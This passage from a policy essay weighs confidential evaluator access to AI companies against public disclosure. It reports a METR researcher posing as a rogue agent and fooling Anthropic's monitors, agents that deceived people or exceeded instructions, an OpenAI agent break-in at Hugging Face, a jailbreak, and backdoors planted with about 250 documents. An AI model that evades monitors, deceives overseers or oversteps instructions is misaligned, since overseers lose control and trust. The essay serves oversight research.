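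**Usage logs** record what happened outside the test. If she could compare the advice given to health ministries with the advice given to others, the bias might stand out after a few hundred conversations. Logs of system prompts would help her rule out a business customer's instructions as the cause. Usage logs wouldn't show how the bias got into the model, though, and they are full of customers' secrets. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that a firm using someone else's model typically holds logs of that use, while a regulator who arrives after an accident may have only inputs and outputs unless the company cooperates.

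With the **weights**, she could examine the numbers the model computes internally and have a program search for phrases that change its recommendations. Casper and colleagues describe a way for outsiders to run any procedure they like on the model through the developer's system without being able to copy the weights. But researchers understand only part of what the model's internal numbers mean, so finding nothing would prove little. **Internal documents** might help her more, because a search of the training data could turn up the biased examples. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to source code, training data and internal test results as "currently highly limited".

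An **embedded evaluator** could read the same documents and also ask the engineer who assembled the data why it contains 300 invented conversations with health officials. She would hear about documents she wouldn't have known to request. She could still miss something that staff kept out of writing, and the company might not let her publish everything she found.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The broadest use of private access so far was for METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it nonpublic information, including how the companies themselves used those models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human knowing or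 agreeing.

METR sent each company a questionnaire. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that METR's contacts passed the answers to their superiors, lawyers and communications staff reviewed them, and METR received a "Very Official Response". METR could ask only about dangers it already had in mind, such as neuralese. A friend of Cotra's compared this to inspecting a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

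The companies could redact whatever they had shared. That process took months, and until it was over, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When other experts could join the discussion, they raised many considerations that the group hadn't thought of. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy within the organization, with the strictest confining information to an internal silo. Such rules make companies more willing to share, but they also delay the criticism from colleagues that usually catches a researcher's mistakes.

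One METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent and trying to get past the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. During that time he couldn't tell even his own manager how the work was going. He disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But he had planned in private notes, and METR concluded that monitors able to read those notes would have caught him almost immediately. Since AI agents do most of their difficult planning in written reasoning, which monitors can read, METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

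The rest of the evidence came from benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, public reports, and incidents that the companies described privately. METR found that agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the job or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case of an agent taking extreme steps to gain long-term power.

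METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

METR couldn't have tested the monitors or studied the unreleased models without this access. But its confidence in monitoring depends partly on the companies' own statements about how their models work. All four companies said, for example, that they didn't use neuralese. METR's tests of how well models performed without written reasoning give some independent support for this, but METR still had to rely partly on the companies' word. Members of the public also have to trust METR, because they can't see the evidence that the companies redacted.

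### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher, all from safety nonprofits, to examine its agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three could see and publish. OpenAI planned a two-day visit at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days.

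For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. For the last visit it added 1,196, some of them duplicates, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used a shared message board. The reviewers substantially revised their report after each return visit. They faced a problem like the newspaper publishers' in the copyright case, since a sample that the company selects may leave out what matters.

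By the end of the review, the reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, and had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had encrypted and shut down, or retrieve data directly from the company's systems. The reviewers and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The agreed scope excluded the causes of the behavior in training, how well the company's safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI had investigated the incident well.

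OpenAI let the reviewers describe the general scope and terms of the arrangement, but it could redact any other nonpublic information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. In the public version they could quote only thirty, so they paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how it had trained the main model. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

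That statement is useful because it lets readers judge how much the redactions matter without learning the secrets. But investigators who need a company's permission to return will always have some reason to be gentle, and the statement can't change that. The reviewers admit they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

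According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the review was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own account was 37. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wants AI companies to give investigators the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and would consider requiring this by law after serious incidents.

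METR also got less access than its own standard for a thorough investigation requires. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the requirements: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews, and automated searches of the training data for similar behavior. Ideally, researchers would also retrain a model without parts of its data to see whether the behavior disappeared. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October that METR was investigating Anthropic's break-ins too.

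### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites their work on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as an example of deeper access than most outsiders get. Government evaluators don't need a developer's money and can use intelligence that private evaluators never see, but they still need the developer's consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both bodies as voluntary.

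AISI had the skill and access to test OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, but no power to delay the model's release until it had finished testing. Its experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting around the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI was unable to test the final version properly. Buyers and the public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's account of the most important result, whether the fix worked.

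### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe a model's training, follow decisions about the model, talk to staff, and check whether the company kept its safety promises. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had defined outside assessments differently, as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. An evaluator with an employee's access could also find problems that the company had made no claim about.

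Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets or that evaluators would take those secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company staff observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic said the Reuters report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of evaluators' reports.

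Ten days later, Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers, from narrow investigations that need approval to publish, through broader ones that don't, to METR's employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Here are the terms for two evaluators at each company:

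| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without a company veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Material for its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
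| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected unreleased models, relevant training data, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Selected unreleased models, and the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

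METR's six employees at Anthropic have desks and company hardware, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Anthropic withholds the model's architecture because the evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The precaution is understandable, but architecture determines whether a model can reason in neuralese, so Anthropic is withholding one of the facts METR most wanted for its Frontier Risk Report.

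OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Its first project with METR covers one training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Goodfire, the remaining partner, studies models' internal computations, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but says the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its safety rules.

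Apollo can publish what employees tell it in interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her team skipped a test to meet a deadline. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and no record survives, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it cannot report what she said. The rule makes some sense because employees can be mistaken, but it gives OpenAI a good deal of control over evidence that only insiders can supply.

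Employees also have to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and disputed Balesni's account, according to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but either way OpenAI's remaining staff have a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

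### What the first results show

Embedded evaluators have already found weaknesses that an ordinary user could not have looked for. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the software OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

A company can also let an evaluator compare its public report with the private version without embedding anyone. Anthropic did this for METR's 2025 review of an early risk report, and also gave written answers and arranged staff interviews. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's criticisms was that a survey of how people used the model was too small, and its questions too broad, to reveal much about risk.

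In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

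Anthropic's public statement encouraged readers to imagine a lower number, though it was not false. METR could correct that impression because it had seen the figures and was free to discuss them. Brinsa rightly complains that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation, although they did learn the most important number.

### Money and independence

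The six-day review at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. Most of the 1,300 transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so AI agents did much of the analysis, at about $300 per transcript. METR took no other payment for the work, in line with its usual policy.

Apollo's first project needs six people for four months. By contrast, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Few universities could afford even the OpenAI review, so outside scrutiny at this scale depends on donors, governments or the companies themselves.

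Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet this standard, but it is less clear whether Accenture does. Anthropic is paying Accenture for its work, and Tom's Guide points out that the two companies already had a joint business group. Accenture is too large to need Anthropic's fees, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant other business with the laboratories they assess.

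### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers will never work inside Anthropic. They can apply to OpenAI and Anthropic for free credits, which mainly pay for ordinary queries, or buy access like anyone else. But a researcher looking for dangerous behavior often violates the terms of service, for example by trying to defeat a safety filter, and the company may close her account or sue.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies make two promises to researchers. The first is not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the usual rules for reporting flaws. The second is not to suspend the researchers' accounts, because a suspension can end a project overnight without a lawsuit. An independent body such as a university would check who qualified for this second protection.

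American law only partly protects researchers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but the policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also may not cover research on political bias, which isn't a security flaw in the usual sense. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting such AI research from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' main obstacle was the companies' control over accounts, which an exemption wouldn't change.

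The European Union has gone further for social media and search engines. Under its Digital Services Act, a national regulator, rather than the company, approves researchers who study large-scale risks, and the biggest platforms must then give them data. A platform can object that a request would expose its trade secrets, but it has to suggest another way to provide the data. The EU's AI Act gives independent researchers no similar right to examine a model.

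### Checking a claim without seeing the secret

Cryptography and special hardware could let outsiders check some claims without seeing the secret information behind them. In the ministry case, the developer might say that its training data contain nothing designed to favor the sister company, but refuse to show anyone the data.

A developer could start by publishing a **cryptographic fingerprint** of the data. A standard program turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same string. If a court later obtained the data, it could compute the fingerprint again and confirm that the developer hadn't deleted anything since publishing it. For a short secret, such as the number of failures in 100 trials, the developer would have to attach a long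 random number before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, anyone could compute the fingerprints of all 101 possible answers and see which one matched.

A fingerprint doesn't reveal what is in the file. To check the contents without seeing the documents, the evaluator could use **secure hardware**, a processor with a sealed area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to inspect. She would write a program that counts the documents mentioning both a health ministry and the sister company, and run it on the data inside the sealed area. The chip would then sign a statement that this exact program, run on data with the published fingerprint, had found 300 matches.

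Searching all the data is much better than reading a sample. In a set of 10 billion documents, a random sample of a million would have only a 3% chance of including any of the 300. Even a few hundred documents can matter, because in 2025 researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could create a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights.

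The weak point is the chip. Also in 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from recent secure processors made by Intel and AMD. With those keys, an attacker could forge the signed statements. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has in its own datacenter. The evaluator would be safer with a machine that neither side controlled.

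With a **zero-knowledge proof**, evaluators don't have to trust the chip. The proof shows mathematically that someone carried out a computation correctly on secret information, without revealing that information. A developer could use one to prove that a particular answer came from the model whose weights have a published fingerprint, which would prevent the developer from substituting a better-behaved model during a test.

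These proofs take a long time to produce. A 2024 method called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, which would normally take a fraction of a second. At that rate, a thousand proofs would take more than ten days, and frontier models are much larger. Proving that the company had trained its model on the fingerprinted data and nothing else would be far harder. The evaluator would also have to suspect the health ministry connection before she could write a program to search for it.

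## Whether researcher access can replace public disclosure

Outside evaluators have learned things about frontier AI that the public could not have, and companies would much rather give a few evaluators access than disclose information publicly. People want public disclosure for at least six purposes: to measure a known behavior, find unforeseen problems, check a company's claims, help users choose, support lawsuits, and let citizens judge those in power. Researcher access can replace disclosure only for the purposes it serves about as well as disclosure does.

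Suppose a popular chatbot responds to about one in every 10,000 messages by telling the user to stop taking a prescribed medicine without asking a doctor. At ChatGPT's July 2025 rate of 18 billion messages a week, this would happen 1.8 million times a week.

### Measuring a known behavior

An evaluator who wants to know whether the chatbot does this doesn't need every conversation. If she takes a random sample of 30,000, each one has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of being free of the bad advice, so:

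probability of at least one case = 1 − (9,999 ÷ 10,000)^30,000 ≈ 95%

A random sample of 30,000 conversations is about equally informative whether it is drawn from ten million or a billion, and the rest can stay private.

A researcher would need a large sample to accurately measure the rate of something that happens in 1 in 10,000 conversations. In 30,000 conversations she would expect three cases, and if she found exactly three, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 3,400. In a million conversations she would expect 100 cases and could usually estimate the rate to within about 20%. A sample that large is practical, since OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT drew one of about that size.

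But the calculation is reliable only if the sample represents the chatbot's users. OpenAI's study, for example, left out users under 18. If the chatbot gives its bad advice mostly to teenagers, a bigger sample drawn in the same way would narrow the margin of error but still underestimate how often the chatbot gives bad advice.

She also has to know what she is looking for. Reading 30,000 conversations at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours, so in practice software screens them first. A program that catches all three cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would leave her about 300 conversations, which she could read in two days. But a program written to find dangerous medical advice will miss an invented court case.

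### Problems nobody was looking for

Perhaps the chatbot gives the bad advice only about a heart drug whose Portuguese brand name is used elsewhere for a vitamin pill. A reviewer in London might think the answer was sensible. A pharmacist in Porto would see the mistake at once, but no company is likely to have invited her to review the chatbot's answers.

A few expert reviewers can miss what a large and varied public would catch. If three reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of noticing a problem, at least one will notice it 78% of the time. If 3,000 readers each have only a 1 in 1,000 chance, also independently, at least one will notice it 95% of the time. The figure for the reviewers is probably lower in practice, because they tend to have similar training and read the same material, so their chances aren't independent.

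The objection is that 3,000 people would have to look at the right conversation, and if a company published a billion of them, nobody would read most of them. Selected reviewers can also see things that would never appear in a public log, and an embedded evaluator can ask an engineer what worries him. In the case of the Portuguese drug, a public place to report bad answers might be a cheaper remedy than public disclosure or researcher access, because the users who receive those answers already have the transcripts.

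### Checking what a company says

Access works best for checking a claim. Suppose the company says that its chatbot gives this advice in fewer than 1 in 50,000 conversations. If that were true, a random sample of 30,000 would contain three or more cases only about 2% of the time. An evaluator who found three could say publicly that the claim was probably false, without quoting any patient. This kind of check is the "verify" half of the "trust but verify" approach in the California report on frontier AI.

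Confidential checking can be better than publication, because a company may show an evaluator figures that it would have blacked out in a public document, as Anthropic did when METR checked its claim about faster research. But the company still chooses which claims to make and how to word them, and if the evaluator makes a mistake, nobody else can repeat the calculation.

### Patients, plaintiffs and voters

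A million transcripts would be of little use to a patient choosing between two chatbots. She would learn more from an evaluator's finding that one gives dangerous advice eight times as often as the other, provided the evaluator tested both in the same way and could name them. But the test may not have covered her medicine, or the company may have replaced the model since. People also choose for different reasons, and evaluators can't anticipate every question. A hospital might want to know how recent the medical literature in the training data is, and a short public document could answer that immediately.

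Lawsuits need different evidence. A man who had a stroke after stopping his medicine has his own copy of his conversation with the AI, but he may also want to show that the company knew about the fault. He doesn't need full publication for that, because a court can order the company to hand over its records in confidence, as in the newspapers' case against OpenAI. But he needs enough evidence to begin, because American courts dismiss complaints that rest on guesswork. He might find it in an evaluator's public report, but usually can't get it from her private notes, which she has promised not to share.

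Researcher access helps least with copyright claims. An illustrator who wonders whether Grok was trained on her drawing can't find out from an evaluator's statement that the data include millions of drawings. She needs a list of sources, or a service that checks whether the data contain a drawing she submits. Anyone could use such a service, but it wouldn't show them other people's work.

Citizens have a wider interest in disclosure, because a government might use the chatbot to screen applications for disability benefits, or the developer might have trained it to favor a political party. Supporters of researcher access can reply that voters already leave technical matters to experts, and that few people read the safety file of a nuclear power station. This is reasonable for questions such as how often the screening goes wrong, unless the officials or executives whom voters are trying to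 judge also choose the experts. But experts have no special authority on questions that aren't technical, such as whether a chatbot should refuse to discuss abortion, and the public can't debate the developer's rule on this without seeing it.

### Facebook's missing users

Academics studying social media have already relied on researcher access in place of public data. In 2018 Facebook announced that it would share data on how people used links and posts, so that researchers could study misinformation. Social Science One, a body led by academics, ran the program. According to *Addendum to: Research note*, by researchers who used the data, the dataset covered every link that people had shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017. It gave each link's views, clicks, shares and reactions, broken down by users' country, age, gender and political identity.

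In September 2021 Facebook announced that the American figures it had shared with researchers in February 2020 were wrong. It had accidentally left out users with no detectable political leaning, who made up about half of its users in the United States. Gary King, the Harvard professor who co-chaired Social Science One, said dozens of papers had relied on the data, according to press text reposted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

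The effect on a study could be large, even though the dataset was enormous. If 8% of the links that politically engaged people saw were false, compared with 2% for everyone else, and both halves saw equally many links, a researcher would have reported 8% for the whole country when the true figure was 5%.

ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* recounts how Fabio Giglietto, of the University of Urbino in Italy, discovered the error. He compared the researchers' private data with a report on Facebook's most popular posts that the company had published in August 2021. Facebook blamed a technical error, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it meant to mislead anyone. But specialists with privileged access had missed the mistake for a year and a half, until one of them could check the private figures against a public document.

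### "Independence by permission"

The studies of the 2020 American election were a more careful attempt. Seventeen outside academics worked with Facebook's staff on large Facebook and Instagram experiments. Facebook (2020) promised that participants would give explicit consent, that the researchers would record their hypotheses in advance, and that the results would appear in journals anyone could read. It also planned to release data with identifying details removed, and invited University of Wisconsin professor Michael Wagner to watch the project and comment on it publicly.

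Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says that the company didn't pay the outside academics and that they had "full operational and intellectual independence". Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, counted 18 uses of the word "independent" in Meta's press release. In one experiment, removing reshared posts from people's feeds didn't reduce political polarization and left participants knowing less about politics.

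Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but concluded that the project was not a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta", as he discusses in an interview with Tech Policy Press. Meta had chosen to admit them and could decide whether there would be a second project. His verdict is more troubling than a complaint about bad research, because the people involved had taken nearly every precaution available.

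Outside researchers may also not know what the company is changing while they work. *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* cites the 2020 project as an example of how undisclosed changes to an algorithm can bias a study. If a platform alters its ordinary feed during an experiment, the comparison group no longer sees the ordinary feed, and the researchers may not be measuring what they intended.

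According to a summary of Munger's paper *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, his more basic objection is that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat such studies. He therefore wants regulators to make the companies measure and disclose their own effects. Chatbots change even faster, which strengthens his point. But the companies would be producing evidence about themselves, so somebody outside would still have to check it.

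### Europe's legal right to data

Companies can also end access that they grant voluntarily. Twitter stopped giving academics free access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) instead gives researchers a right to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

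The article gives researchers two routes to platform data. Under paragraph 12, in force since 2023, they can collect in bulk what anyone can see on the site, and the platforms decide on applications. Paragraph 4 covers internal data, such as which posts each user saw or the results of a test of the algorithm, and a national regulator decides on applications.

When X, formerly Twitter, chose which researchers got data through the paragraph 12 route, it accepted 4.7% of requests, according to Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. It rejected applicants who couldn't prove that they would use the data solely to study large-scale risks. The European Commission rejected that test, holding that applicants don't have to prove that the data could serve only one purpose, as *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org,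 reports. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers, according to Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*.

Researchers can also sue. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, free access to public data before the Hungarian elections. The group had lost an earlier case about the German elections because it sued too late. In July the Commission accepted X's plan to improve, but *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) reports that none of the applications to X in one public tracker had led to direct access. A legal right to access has clearly helped, but enforcing it took a fine and a lawsuit.

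The paragraph 4 route, which opened in October 2025, is the closer test of whether access can replace disclosure, and it has been slow. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reports in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that, according to an official, no researcher had yet obtained any data.

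The procedure has many steps. Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, lists a preliminary check, a full assessment, a formal request to the platform, possible objections from the platform, and mediation. One team of researchers that wanted TikTok's data waited about 80 working days, nearly four months, to learn that it had failed five of seven criteria. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), the researchers say the regulator wanted better proof that they were independent of commercial interests and a fuller justification of the data and time periods they had requested.

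Such demands are reasonable if the data are sensitive, but they favor researchers who already know which data they want. CELE's *Data Access for Researchers* objects that limiting access to research on the "systemic risks" in the law narrows what anyone can study. Platforms have to publish catalogues of the data they hold so that researchers can request data they have never seen, so even this private access depends on a public document.

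Researchers also can't be sure that they have received everything. Stravato Emes cites studies in which the platforms' research connections omitted about half of what Instagram showed users on its Explore page and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed. Democracy Reporting International (2025) reports that TikTok makes civil society researchers work in a "clean room", where it checks every program they run and lets them take out only totals. At a Paris meeting in November 2026, Commission official Victor Alamercery said that researchers would have to check platforms' internal data against other sources. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* reports that the examples given were advertising archives, transparency reports and court documents, nearly all of which are public. Giglietto found Facebook's error in the same way.

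### ChatGPT comes under the same rules

Article 40 will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027 because the Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold for designation, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

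It is unclear how much access researchers will get. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that many conversations never involve a web search, and that the Commission may or may not treat the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. An evaluator studying ChatGPT's medical advice could therefore find that the law covers an answer based on a web page but not the same answer from the model's memory. The right to public data is also less useful for ChatGPT than for X, because almost nothing that people type into ChatGPT is public.

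An early request about another AI product shows what the law might achieve. AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, asked for Google's figures on how many people still visit websites after reading the AI-written summaries above its search results. Only Google can answer that properly, and the answer would not expose any user. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for this work, but the group mentions only a request in its announcement.

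### What a financial auditor does differently

Investors have relied on confidential inspection for much longer. A publicly traded company's auditor reads contracts, payrolls and bank records that shareholders never see. She asks banks to confirm balances directly, tests a sample of transactions, and signs a public opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture. If she is careless, investors may be able to sue her firm, and a regulator can fine it or bar it from taking new clients.

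AI evaluators face much less risk than accountants do if they are wrong. They also have no agreed rules to apply. Accountants share detailed standards on when a company may count a sale as income, but nobody has settled how many evasions in 100 trials make a model too dangerous to release. An evaluator who calls a model "acceptable" may only mean that she personally would accept it.

More importantly, a financial audit doesn't replace disclosure. A company publishes its sales, debts and profits, and an auditor vouches for them. If an AI company gave evaluators access but published only their verdict, the public would have the equivalent of an auditor's opinion without the accounts.

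Published accounts also let other people catch the auditor's mistakes. For years EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, which collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. Journalists and investors had questioned Wirecard's figures long before that, which would have been harder if they had seen only EY's opinion.

The Digital Services Act is closer to this model than most AI evaluations are. It requires very large platforms to publish risk assessments and reports from yearly outside audits, and ChatGPT will have to do the same. From 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers to publish similar documents with redactions.

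### When access comes closest

These cases suggest six conditions under which access could do most of the work of disclosure.

| Condition | What can go wrong without it | Nearest example so far |
|---|---|---|
| A legal right to access | The company withdraws it, as Twitter did | Article 40, which a Berlin court enforced against X |
| The company selects neither the reviewers nor the data | X turns away nearly everyone; Facebook leaves out half its American users | Regulators choose researchers under paragraph 4, but platforms still supply the data |
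| Freedom to publish | The public never hears the awkward findings | METR's terms at Anthropic, which give the company no veto |
| Several competing reviewers | One team's mistake goes unchallenged | OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators, though they mostly study different things |
| Money from elsewhere | Reviewers learn to please the company | The election researchers, who took no pay from Meta |
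| A public record of what the company withheld | Readers can't tell how much is missing | METR and Redwood's published note on OpenAI's redactions |

The second condition is the hardest to meet, because only the company has the logs. It could help for the company to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a numbered list of all its stored conversations before a public lottery picks the 30,000 that the evaluator reads. The company could still leave out some conversations when it makes the list, so the evaluator would need to compare the list's length with other evidence, such as the traffic figures that the company gives investors.

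Competing reviewers are useful only if they examine the same material separately. Two teams could receive the same 30,000 conversations and publish their counts on the same day. If one reported three cases of dangerous advice and the other reported 40, readers would learn that the counts depended mostly on how each team defined dangerous advice.

The Enron scandal shows the risk of letting a company pay its own reviewers. In 2000, Enron, an energy company, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. The next year, Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud. For AI, a government could instead charge developers a fee and have a public body choose and pay the reviewers. Developers would still bear the cost, but reviewers wouldn't risk losing a client by writing a harsh report.

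Freedom to publish needs some limits, since reviewers will see trade secrets and personal data. The company could ask for specific redactions within a few weeks, and an outside official could decide any dispute. METR's long wait for companies to finish redacting its Frontier Risk Report shows why a deadline is necessary. According to the European Commission (2025), vetted researchers under Article 40 must commit to making their results public free of charge.

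No AI company or government has met all six conditions. If one did, confidential access would probably work as well as publication for measuring known behavior and checking claims, and do far less damage to users' privacy. But the illustrator still wouldn't find out about her drawing, and voters still wouldn't see the chatbot's rules.

### Would the public read it anyway?

Critics of researcher access can reply that even under perfect conditions, the public depends on the reviewers. A citizen can find out who pays them and what they withheld, but she can't examine the evidence herself. Because the work requires specialized skills, reviewers will often have worked for the companies they review, or hope to.

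Supporters of researcher access answer that members of the public would have to rely on someone else even if everything were published. One person reading a billion conversations at two minutes each would need more than 16,000 working years. Even documents that governments require companies to publish attract few readers. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls the reports that platforms publish under the DSA "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Most people would learn what was in the raw material from a journalist or an academic, and would have to decide whether to trust that person.

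This is right about reading, but when the evidence is public, a doubter can test what the expert said without the company's permission, and one persistent doubter may be enough to find a mistake. Reading the evidence is also getting easier. Scott and Jahangir's publication built a library of the DSA reports in which an AI assistant can find relevant passages and cite them by page. The tool has limitations, but a parent who wants to know what a platform found out about children no longer has to read every report.

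Language models can search published conversations for clues to who wrote them, which makes publishing those conversations more dangerous. By making large amounts of text easier to read, the models strengthen the case for publishing companies' rules, claims and audit reports, but they weaken the case for publishing what users type.
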